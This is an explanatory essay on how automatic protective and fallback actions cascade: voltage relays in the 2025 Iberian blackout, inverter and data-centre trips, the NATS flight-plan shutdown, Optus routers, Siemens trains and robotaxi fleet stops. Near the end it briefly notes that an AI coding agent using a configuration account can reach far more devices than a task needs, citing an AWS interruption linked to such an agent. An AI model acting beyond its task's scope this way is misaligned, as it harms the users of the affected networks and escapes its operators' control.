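Suppose a solar farm's relay has a threshold of 440 kV and a delay of half a second. If switching a nearby line raises the voltage to 445 kV for a tenth of a second, the farm stays connected, whereas a relay without a delay would have disconnected it unnecessarily. But if the voltage jumps to 520 kV and stays there, the equipment is exposed to it for the full half second. Many relays therefore have two stages, with a long delay for a slight excess and a very short one for a severe excess.

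Where the relay measures voltage also matters. Grid rules usually apply at the connection point, where the owner's network meets the public one. The relay may be several kilometres away, inside the solar farm, and the voltage changes along the cables and transformers between them. The voltage can be 1.11 per unit at the relay and 1.08 at the connection point. A relay set to trip at 1.10 then disconnects the farm even though the voltage at the connection point is still within the range the farm must tolerate.

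Owners have good reasons to choose low thresholds and short delays. High voltage breaks down insulation and destroys the semiconductors in inverters, the electronic converters that turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current. The owner pays for a ruined inverter, but loses only a little revenue by disconnecting for a few minutes. Disconnecting one small plant hardly affects the grid. This reasoning is sound for each plant separately, but when hundreds of owners follow it, their plants all disconnect in the same disturbance.

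Overvoltage adds a further difficulty, because the plants that disconnect may be the ones holding the voltage down. In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth in every cycle without doing net work. This is called reactive power and is measured in megavars (Mvar). Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long high-voltage lines produce reactive power when they carry little current, so voltages tend to climb on a lightly loaded grid. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the surplus.

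### A cascade at one point on the grid

A rule of thumb gives the size of the effect:

change in voltage ÷ nominal voltage ≈ change in reactive power ÷ short-circuit power

Short-circuit power measures how well the rest of the grid keeps the voltage steady at a given point. At a 400 kV substation with a short-circuit power of 10,000 MVA, losing 150 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage by about 150 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 per cent, or 6 kV.

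Suppose three solar farms, A, B and C, each absorb 150 Mvar at this substation. Their relays have thresholds of 432, 437 and 442 kV, and the voltage is 428 kV. Then a shunt reactor that was absorbing another 150 Mvar fails.

| Event | Thresholds of 432, 437 and 442 kV | All thresholds at 440 kV |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 428 kV | 428 kV |
| Reactor fails | 434 kV, so A disconnects | 434 kV, all farms stay connected |
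| A has gone | 440 kV, so B disconnects | |
| B has gone | 446 kV, so C disconnects | |
| Final voltage | 452 kV | 434 kV |

The reactor accounts for 6 kV of the rise in the middle column, and the relays account for the other 18 kV. Each relay protected its own farm from a voltage above its threshold, but at B and C, earlier disconnections had helped raise the voltage to that level.

Giving all the farms a threshold of 440 kV stops the cascade here because it leaves 12 kV between the starting voltage and the lowest threshold, instead of 4 kV. The same setting would not help if the grid were already at 435 kV. The reactor's failure would then raise the voltage to 441 kV, all three farms would disconnect at once, and the voltage would reach 459 kV. Because identical settings make farms disconnect together instead of one after another, they are safe only if the grid operator keeps the normal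 voltage well below them.

The farms could also respond to the voltage. If each absorbed an extra 30 Mvar when the voltage reached 434 kV, the three together would bring it down by 3.6 kV, to 430.4 kV. That is below the lowest of the original thresholds, and farm A would stay connected as long as its relay's delay was longer than the farms' response time.

Many solar farms instead run at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A 750 MW farm that absorbs 0.2 Mvar per megawatt absorbs 150 Mvar at full output and 75 Mvar at half. When prices fall and the farm halves its output, the voltage at this substation rises by 3 kV, even though no relay has acted.

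### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the blackout cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated. It published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026 and presented the main findings the same day in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage grids.

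Half an hour earlier, power and voltage had started to swing back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the report, describes one episode from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly in Iberia, and another from 12:19 to 12:22, when large parts of the European grid swung against each other. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spanish exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

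Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in service. Staff in Spain switch these reactors by hand, and they had no time to connect the rest.

From 12:32:00 large Spanish renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW. The load that local networks drew from the high-voltage grid grew by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems were disconnecting themselves. Then the large disconnections began:

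| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on overvoltage, with 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
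| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The three large losses totalled 2,010 MW. Including the earlier reductions, Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. Each disconnection reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage at the plants still connected, as in the three-farm example.

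Both countries had relays to protect the grid against a loss of generation. When frequency falls too far, the relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. They worked as designed on 28 April, but the underlying problem was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to worsen by reducing the load on the lines. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's conclusion that Iberia would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia, the stored energy of spinning generators that slows changes in frequency.

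The scale that European operators use to classify incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. According to a passage of the report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds. The high voltage that drove the cascade therefore did not count as a violation, although the blackout itself received the highest rating.

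### How many disconnections broke the rules

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), argues from the panel's report that there were at least nine incorrect disconnections and that no grid operator could have planned for them. Operators prepare for the loss of any single element, a standard known as N-1, and Red Eléctrica describes the event as at least "N-9". The company has an obvious interest in this reading, but Digital Substation, which has no such interest, counts ten or more disconnections that breached requirements.

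Some of the relays at fault had thresholds below the voltage that the rules required their plants to withstand. Others had no delay to let a brief peak pass, or measured the voltage away from the connection point.

Other plants could disconnect early without breaking any rule. Spanish regulations allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV in transient conditions, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin was therefore zero or 5 kV. In the three-farm example, losing one reactor would have used up that margin. Portugal's operating limit was 420 kV.

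The panel gave no figure for the plants that complied with unsuitable rules. In its presentation, ENTSO-E combines them with the plants that broke the rules, describing "many" settings that either diverged from requirements or "were not aligned with system needs". A complete count may never be possible. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that it could not determine why some plants had disconnected because their owners had no fault recordings. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events. Nine or ten is therefore a minimum for the disconnections that broke the rules.

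One of the disconnections near Badajoz shows how hard it can be to tell whether a relay acted too early. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report, gives the grid voltage at that moment as 435.4 kV, just above the limit. But instruments calculate voltage over a short window, and the panel warned that the loss of the plant might already have affected this reading. If the voltage was below 435 kV before the plant disconnected, the relay probably acted too early, but if it was above, a plant required to stay connected up to 435 kV was entitled to disconnect. Red Eléctrica maintains that the high-voltage grid was within its operating limits when the incorrect disconnections took place.

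### Why the panel named no single cause

The panel concluded that "a combination of several key factors" caused the blackout, and it declined to assign liability, which is a matter for national authorities. Its diagram of causes includes the fixed power factor of renewable plants, the manually operated reactors, the narrow voltage margin, the disconnections, and conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Several large stations reached their required value less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for falling short.

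Red Eléctrica mainly blames the conventional stations. It cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if those stations absorbed more reactive power. The simulations are strong evidence that more absorption would have prevented the blackout, but weaker evidence about who was responsible for providing it. Reactors that switched automatically might also have absorbed the extra reactive power, as might renewable plants that responded to voltage, which Spanish rules did not then require them to do.

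In a preliminary study, Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, point to the choice of power stations running that day. They found that only one gas-fired combined-cycle unit was connected in Andalusia and only one nuclear unit in the central region, which left few machines able to adjust the voltage continuously. They used regional inertia to measure this shortage. Their argument concerns the voltage control that such machines provide, so the panel's finding that more inertia would not have prevented the collapse does not refute it. Red Eléctrica replies that the panel did not list its scheduling of generation among the causes.

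According to Science Media Centre España, ENTSO-E board chair Damián Cortinas told reporters that the problem was voltage control, "regardless of the type of generation". That fits the evidence better than blaming solar power or the relays alone. The relays turned a voltage problem into a blackout within about 30 seconds, but most of them would not have tripped if voltage had been better controlled.

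### Solar farms and a frequency that never occurred

A similar weakness had appeared in the United States nine years earlier. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned through mountain passes east of Los Angeles that carry several major power lines. *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV*, from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, counts 13 faults on 500 kV lines and two on 287 kV lines. Protection systems cleared the faults normally, but after one of them, solar farms across a wide area cut their output by about 1,200 MW.

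The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the US grid and much of Canada's, investigated the loss with its western regional counterpart. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) describes collecting data from 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, so a fault in one product could not explain the loss. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* gives two mechanisms. Some inverters stopped because their near-instantaneous calculation of the frequency was wrong. Owners or manufacturers had set others to stop feeding in power whenever the voltage left the range from 0.9 to 1.1 per unit.

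A simple way to calculate frequency shows how the error can arise. On a 60 Hz grid the voltage crosses zero every 8.33 milliseconds. A fault distorts the wave and can move a crossing. If one crossing comes half a millisecond late, the gap grows to 8.83 milliseconds, and a controller that uses only this gap calculates

1 ÷ (2 × 0.00883) ≈ 56.6 Hz

Such a frequency would indicate a severe shortage of generation, and an inverter set to trip at 57 Hz without delay would disconnect. A controller that timed six full cycles would measure 100.5 milliseconds instead of 100 and calculate 59.7 Hz. The longer measurement takes a tenth of a second, which is acceptable because a large grid's frequency cannot fall by several hertz within a few milliseconds.

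The voltage setting responded to a real condition rather than an error. A nearby fault pulls the voltage below 0.9 per unit, usually for less than a tenth of a second. An inverter that stops then avoids operating in abnormal conditions, but it also withdraws its power just after a disturbance on the grid.

NERC issued an alert and recommended changes to inverter settings, but the problem persisted. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* analyses a widespread loss of solar generation in Utah on 10 April 2023, nearly seven years after the Blue Cut fire, and refers to many similar events in between.

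### Data centres that counted to three

Large consumers can disconnect themselves too. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts voltage surges to earth, failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Within the next minute and a half, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid, none of it disconnected by the grid company.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the loss to two automatic sequences, each reasonable. The line's own protection disconnected it within 42 milliseconds and then tried to reconnect it. Grid companies use automatic reclosing because most faults on overhead lines, such as those caused by lightning, disappear once the line is briefly switched off. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another fault. The original fault and the reclosing attempts, three at each end of the line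 with the first pair simultaneous, caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the computers to batteries or a flywheel when the grid voltage dips. Most battery systems switch back as soon as the voltage recovers. Systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine usually stay off the grid until someone reconnects them. Some operators had added a counter that moved the site to backup power if the voltage dipped a set number of times within a given period, typically three times in one minute. The site then stayed on backup power until staff switched it back by hand.

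The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and stayed off for hours. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators had to switch off capacitors, which inject reactive power, to lower it.

For the data centres this was a success, because their computers kept running. Power Magazine points out that the resulting trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. The counter is easy to justify for a single site, since batteries can cover only short interruptions and repeated dips suggest that a longer interruption may follow. With only one attempt to reclose the line, a counter set to three would have stayed at two. But fewer attempts also mean that more lines stay out of service after faults that would have cleared.

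On 17 February 2025 another 1,500 MW of data centre load moved to backup power in the same area, according to the grid operator PJM, though NERC's chief engineer put the figure at 1,800 MW. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports PJM's largest case so far, in which about 3,800 MW disconnected from the grid after a fault on a 230 kV line. Wharton, an engineering manager at PJM, thinks the likely reason was the data centres' response to low voltage. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid."

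### Ride-through and its price

The main remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a generator or large load to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The rule is usually a curve of voltage against time. It might require a plant to stay connected indefinitely between 0.9 and 1.1 per unit, for one second at 1.15, and for a few cycles at 1.2. The owner may let the relay disconnect the plant to protect equipment only when a disturbance falls outside the curve. An inverter that stays connected but feeds in no power still gives the grid little help.

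This leaves the owner with more risk. A machine that could have disconnected at 1.1 per unit now has to stay connected at higher voltage, which ages its insulation and may destroy an inverter whose components have little margin. Owners can buy stronger equipment for new plants, but some old inverters cannot meet a new curve at any setting. The regulator then has to either require an expensive replacement or grant an exemption, which leaves a plant that may disconnect in the next disturbance.

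Grid operators can bear part of the cost instead. If Spain kept its 400 kV grid below 420 kV, as the panel recommends, a plant that disconnects at 435 kV would have a margin of 15 kV without changing its equipment. The operator would have to add reactors or pay additional power stations to absorb reactive power on sunny days when demand is low.

Audits of relay settings cost less. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the panel's advice to check thresholds, minimum delays and measuring points, including those on transformers that connect several plants. One badly set transformer relay can disconnect every plant behind it, even if the plants' own relays are set correctly. The panel also wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, because a plant that disconnects during a harmless voltage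 peak reveals a setting that could matter in a later emergency.

Rooftop solar systems are hard to audit because operators do not monitor most of them. The panel learned how they behaved mainly from two inverter manufacturers. It recommends that new rules require small systems to tolerate brief high voltage.

Ride-through guidance for generators in North America has become mandatory. In 2016, FERC's Order 828 required ride-through from small generators. In October 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for solar farms, wind farms and batteries that use inverters. FERC approved the ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, in July 2025. The standard allows exemptions for existing plants whose hardware cannot comply.

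Rules for large consumers have lagged behind. NERC's review of the Virginia event, published in January 2025, advised grid companies to require computer models of how large loads respond to disturbances, and to agree limits on how fast such loads may reconnect, since 1,000 MW returning at once would itself be a disturbance. In a March presentation for NERC, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) still listed as open questions whether large loads should register with NERC and whether they needed new standards. NERC (2026) later reviewed cryptocurrency mines that cut their load during ordinary faults. Bernabeu's complaint in the summer of 2026 suggests that the guidance had not yet changed the behaviour of many data centres.

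European regulations already require larger generators to withstand certain disturbances, but the panel's recommendations for closing the gaps are voluntary. A Spanish decree of November 2025 required Red Eléctrica to review, among other things, how plants respond to fast voltage changes and what monitoring they need. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC, proposes further changes to voltage limits and to the networks that several plants share, but its proposals are only advisory. Red Eléctrica says that Spain has adopted or is adopting many of the panel's recommendations. In June 2025, seven weeks after the blackout, the company had called for a review of overvoltage settings in those shared networks.

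## Fallback actions that stop the service

An overvoltage relay disconnects one plant, and the grid normally carries on without it. Other automatic systems stop completely when they meet a situation they cannot handle, and wait for a person. Stopping is a fallback action, which a system is designed to take when it cannot continue normally. It suits a single faulty machine, but on 28 August 2023 a system stopped because of one flight plan that broke no rules, and Britain had no automatic flight-plan processing for six hours.

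### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-static

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a state where it should do no harm, which usually means stopping. Railway engineers have designed systems this way since the nineteenth century. In a train's air brake, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if the pipe breaks.

A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps with less capacity. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have several computers, and another takes over if one fails. A fail-static system keeps its last valid data or settings and stops updating them. If a router's control software crashes, for example, its hardware can go on forwarding traffic using the last list of routes it received.

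Fail-safe design depends on the fallback state being safe in the circumstances. A stationary train is safe on open track, but not in a tunnel filling with smoke. Fail-operational design depends on the backup not sharing the main system's fault. Fail-static design depends on conditions changing slowly, since a router's frozen list of routes becomes outdated when the next cable breaks.

All these designs also assume that only a few units fall back at once. A railway can work around one stopped train, and a network can do without one router. Engineers reviewing a single train's design will not test this assumption, because the train behaves the same whether it stops alone or with thirty others.

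### One flight plan and two identical computers

NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, had elements of all three designs in August 2023. Its flight-plan program extracts the British part of each route and sends it to controllers' displays. The program shuts down if it cannot process a plan safely, and a second computer then takes over. If that fails too, controllers still have up to four hours of stored data.

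The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces how the program handled the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which it received at 8:32 a.m. on a bank holiday Monday. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had added them later. The next candidate was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The program found DVL in the original plan, where it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and so placed the exit from British airspace long before the entry.

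The primary computer disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup computer then received the same flight plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

Staff began entering flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. The stored data grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route, so staff concentrated on correcting it for flights already in the air. At 11:00 NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 it had reduced the limit to 30.

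Restarting the program did not help, because the message switch that feeds it keeps each plan in the queue until the program confirms that processing is complete. The program never finished processing this plan, so the switch sent it again after every restart, and the program shut down again. Engineers from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, estimated that they found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted, but NATS did not contact them until more than four hours into the failure.

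Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and the last restrictions ended at 6:03. According to Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*, the failure affected about 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The independent review panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million and found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure.

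NATS quickly installed a filter to catch similar plans and corrected the software three weeks later. Tests in June 2024 showed that the version that entered service in 2018 had a check NATS had not known about, which would have sent the plan to a person and continued with the others. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

### Ninety routers at their limits

Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, lost its network for about 12 hours on 8 November 2023. About 90 of its routers had disconnected themselves to avoid an overload of routing information, according to a company submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. The limits that triggered the disconnections were default settings.

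A router has limited memory for its list of destinations, so engineers cap the number of routes it will accept. Suppose the cap is 100,000 and the list normally has 80,000 entries. If a partner's network suddenly announces another 30,000, the router can close its connections before its memory fills up. Alternatively, it could fail static by keeping its old list and ignoring the new entries. Closing the connections protects the router and works well when other routers can take over its traffic, but at Optus the other routers received the same flood of information and had similar limits.

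An Optus executive told parliament that the company had rehearsed losing routers across entire states but had no plan for losing all of them, according to Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan* (2023). Optus had several layers of backup, but iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports that these depended on the same group of routers.

The outage also blocked calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* records that Optus first counted 229 failed calls and later corrected this to at least 2,697. The communications regulator eventually found that 2,145 people had been unable to get through.

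Optus fixed the fault by reconfiguring its gateway routers, which connect it to other networks, so they no longer pass on large changes of this kind. The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* quotes the chief executive admitting that the network "should have coped" with the change.

### Trains that needed a technician

At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line. Several generators disconnected almost at once, including part of the Hornsea offshore wind farm, and the grid's frequency fell from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz. At that level, relays disconnected blocks of customers, as they later did in Spain and Portugal. The power cuts affected more than a million customers in England and Wales, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, the final report of E3C, a government committee.

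This fallback action achieved its purpose. The frequency recovered within minutes, and the local network companies had reconnected everyone after about 40 minutes, according to TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*. The choice of which customers to disconnect was less successful, as the relays cut off Newcastle airport, which was not on the list of protected sites but has since been added. Ipswich hospital also lost power, but because of its own protection systems, The Sunday Post reported.

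On the railways around London, the disruption lasted far longer, although almost all the overhead lines stayed live. Two new types of Siemens train, the Class 700 and Class 717, disconnected their motors within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling below 49 Hz. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) counts 29 such trains and two others trapped by them. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset* gives the train operator's higher figure of 60 units.

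The disconnection was reasonable because, outside the specified frequency range, the equipment that feeds the motors may interfere with signalling circuits. The European standard sets a lower limit of 47 Hz for the power supply, but a note in it permits trains to disconnect below 49 Hz. Siemens told the regulator that, in the original design, the equipment would restart by itself once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

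Instead the trains locked themselves out. Drivers could restart those with an older version of the software by resetting the battery, and seven trains recovered this way. On 22 trains with a newer version, the reset had no effect, and a technician had to connect a laptop. The operator sent 18 technicians at first, some of them to trains that were hard to reach.

Siemens had introduced the permanent lock-out to make the trains safer. A driver who did not know that a serious electrical fault had stopped the train might reset it and send power back into damaged equipment. The newer software therefore required a technician to examine the train after certain faults. Siemens included low supply frequency among these faults, although it does not indicate anything wrong with the train.

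The frequency was below 49 Hz for only 33 seconds. Across the rail network that day, operators cancelled 371 trains and cut short or part-cancelled another 220, and full service took up to 24 hours to return. Siemens accepted that low frequency should not cause a permanent lock-out. The regulator's report lists a software patch for Siemens to remove this trigger and a check of every other condition that locks a train permanently.

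### Pulling over and staying put

A driverless car can stop where it is or pull over first. Either may be dangerous, as two events in San Francisco showed.

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The robotaxi therefore pulled over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

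Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane could cause another collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled its software to change how its cars respond to such collisions, but regulators revoked its permit and the company later ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

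On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the situation, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in a spike that staff could not clear quickly.

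Cars wait longer for an answer when their requests arrive together. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. If 300 cars send requests spread over an hour, five arrive each minute and there is hardly any wait. If all 300 send requests at once, the last car waits seven and a half minutes, holding up the traffic behind it.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some must have stopped more than once. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve.

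The consequences for the emergency services were discussed at a city hearing. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The head of the city's emergency department said her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

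Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since changed the software so that cars receive information about power cuts and cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

### Fleet-wide stops in 2026

A larger stop followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, halted in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries.

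*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), attributes the stop more specifically to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that made each car stop where it was. The article also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Baidu has not confirmed this account. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that by early September Baidu had not published a cause or described its repairs, although some of its cars had returned to Wuhan's outer districts in August.

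If the explanation is right, the fallback action relied on a doubtful assumption, because a car that has lost its connection can still detect the road and could in principle drive to a safer place. A Chinese national standard, in its final draft in June 2026, would require cars to respond reasonably by themselves when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Regulators had already suspended new permits for driverless cars, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

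A temporary stop can also become a lasting one if a vehicle runs out of power while it waits. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco in the summer of 2026 drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours.

### How identical software synchronises a stop

Copies of a program, like relays with identical settings, stop together only if the same event triggers them all. A burnt-out motor affects one train, while a fall in grid frequency reaches every train at once. The British rail regulator made this point about the Siemens trains. Most permanent lock-outs result from events on a single train, so a rule that was reasonable for those events had a very different effect when the trigger was the power supply.

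Ordinary reliability figures, such as the failure rate per car, can be the same whether cars stop independently or all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless cars, running day and night, stops and needs help once in every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour, and the chance that ten or more stop in the same hour is roughly one in nine million. If all the stops have a shared trigger, the fleet runs without a stop for about six weeks, and then all 1,000 cars stop together.

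Companies tend to staff their recovery teams for independent faults. NATS had seven terminals for manual entry at its main centre because staff normally used them to correct the few plans that the program rejected. The railway had enough technicians for one or two broken-down trains, and Waymo had enough remote staff for an ordinary Saturday. When one trigger stops many units at once, the demand for help increases many times over, and the stopped units may obstruct one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so that clearing a street could mean moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

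Variety in the software limits the damage. Drivers managed to restart seven trains because Siemens happened not to have finished installing the newer version. Deliberate variety is expensive. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but argued that developing and testing a second flight-plan program would cost too much. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic service that had one.

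A cheaper remedy is to keep the input that stopped the main computer away from the backup. In discussion with the panel, the manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the system should have been designed to do this. It added that the backup existed mainly to cover hardware failures, for which an identical copy is adequate.

### Whether continuing would have been worse

Companies often defend a stop by saying that the alternative was more dangerous. NATS makes this case in its own investigation, noting that safety is its primary legal duty, that the shutdown kept unreliable data away from controllers, and that about 75 per cent of planned flights still operated that day. A false route on a controller's screen could have contributed to a collision.

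NATS also told the panel why the program could not have set the plan aside. The error stopped the program from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The program also could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and if many were, continuing might have spread the errors. Shutting down raised an alarm and brought in an engineer.

The panel still maintained that the design should have quarantined the plan. NATS was right that passing on a corrupt route would have been worse than stopping, but the later discovery about the 2018 version strengthens the panel's position. That version, which ran in NATS's own control centre until 2021, would have handed the plan to a person and carried on.

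NATS estimated that handling 80 per cent of the program's workload by hand would require about 200 extra people in the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, and that they would make more errors. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified hiring them.

For the trains, the argument justifies disconnecting the motors but not keeping them disconnected. Interference with the signals was a reason to stop drawing power for 33 seconds. After the frequency recovered, the trains could have restarted automatically. The regulator thought this would have minimised disruption without adding risk.

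Waymo's case is harder to settle. A car that enters a dark junction after misjudging the traffic could kill someone, and a request for confirmation reduces that risk if the answer comes quickly. But a car that waits at the junction for several minutes may block an ambulance. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo has chosen to have its cars ask less often during power cuts. Its account omits how often remote staff had corrected a car's judgement, a figure outsiders would need to estimate the added risk.

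## Network automation that changes more than intended

The British trains and the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped together because one event reached many machines running the same software. Software that configures networks can also stop many machines at once, even with no outside event, because it can log in to thousands of them and change them all. In 2021 a single command cut Facebook off from the internet. In November 2026 installing one device in Arkansas led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures across the United States.

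### Targets, order and blast radius

A gas regulator controls one pressure by moving one valve, so the worst it can do is open or close that valve fully. A configuration program uses stored credentials to log in to each target on a list and make a change, so the damage it can do depends mostly on the list. Restarting three routers may go unnoticed, but running the same code on a list of 3,000 can take down a country's network.

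The program usually builds these lists from a query, such as "every router in Leeds that runs version 4". If someone leaves out the city, the query is still valid but returns more routers. An AI agent that uses the program's account can reach the same routers. An interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was linked to an AI coding agent raised this concern.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose two cables connect a city to the rest of the network, and a program has to upgrade the equipment on both. The city stays connected if the program finishes the first before starting the second, but starting the second too early cuts the city off, even though the program makes the same changes to the same devices. If the program reaches the city through those cables, it can no longer undo the mistake.

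The blast radius of a change is the part of the system it could affect, which can be much larger than the scope of the task, the part someone meant to change. If a program has to update one router in a network of 2,000, the blast radius might be the 500 routers its account can access, or all 2,000 if the updated router passes on bad route information.

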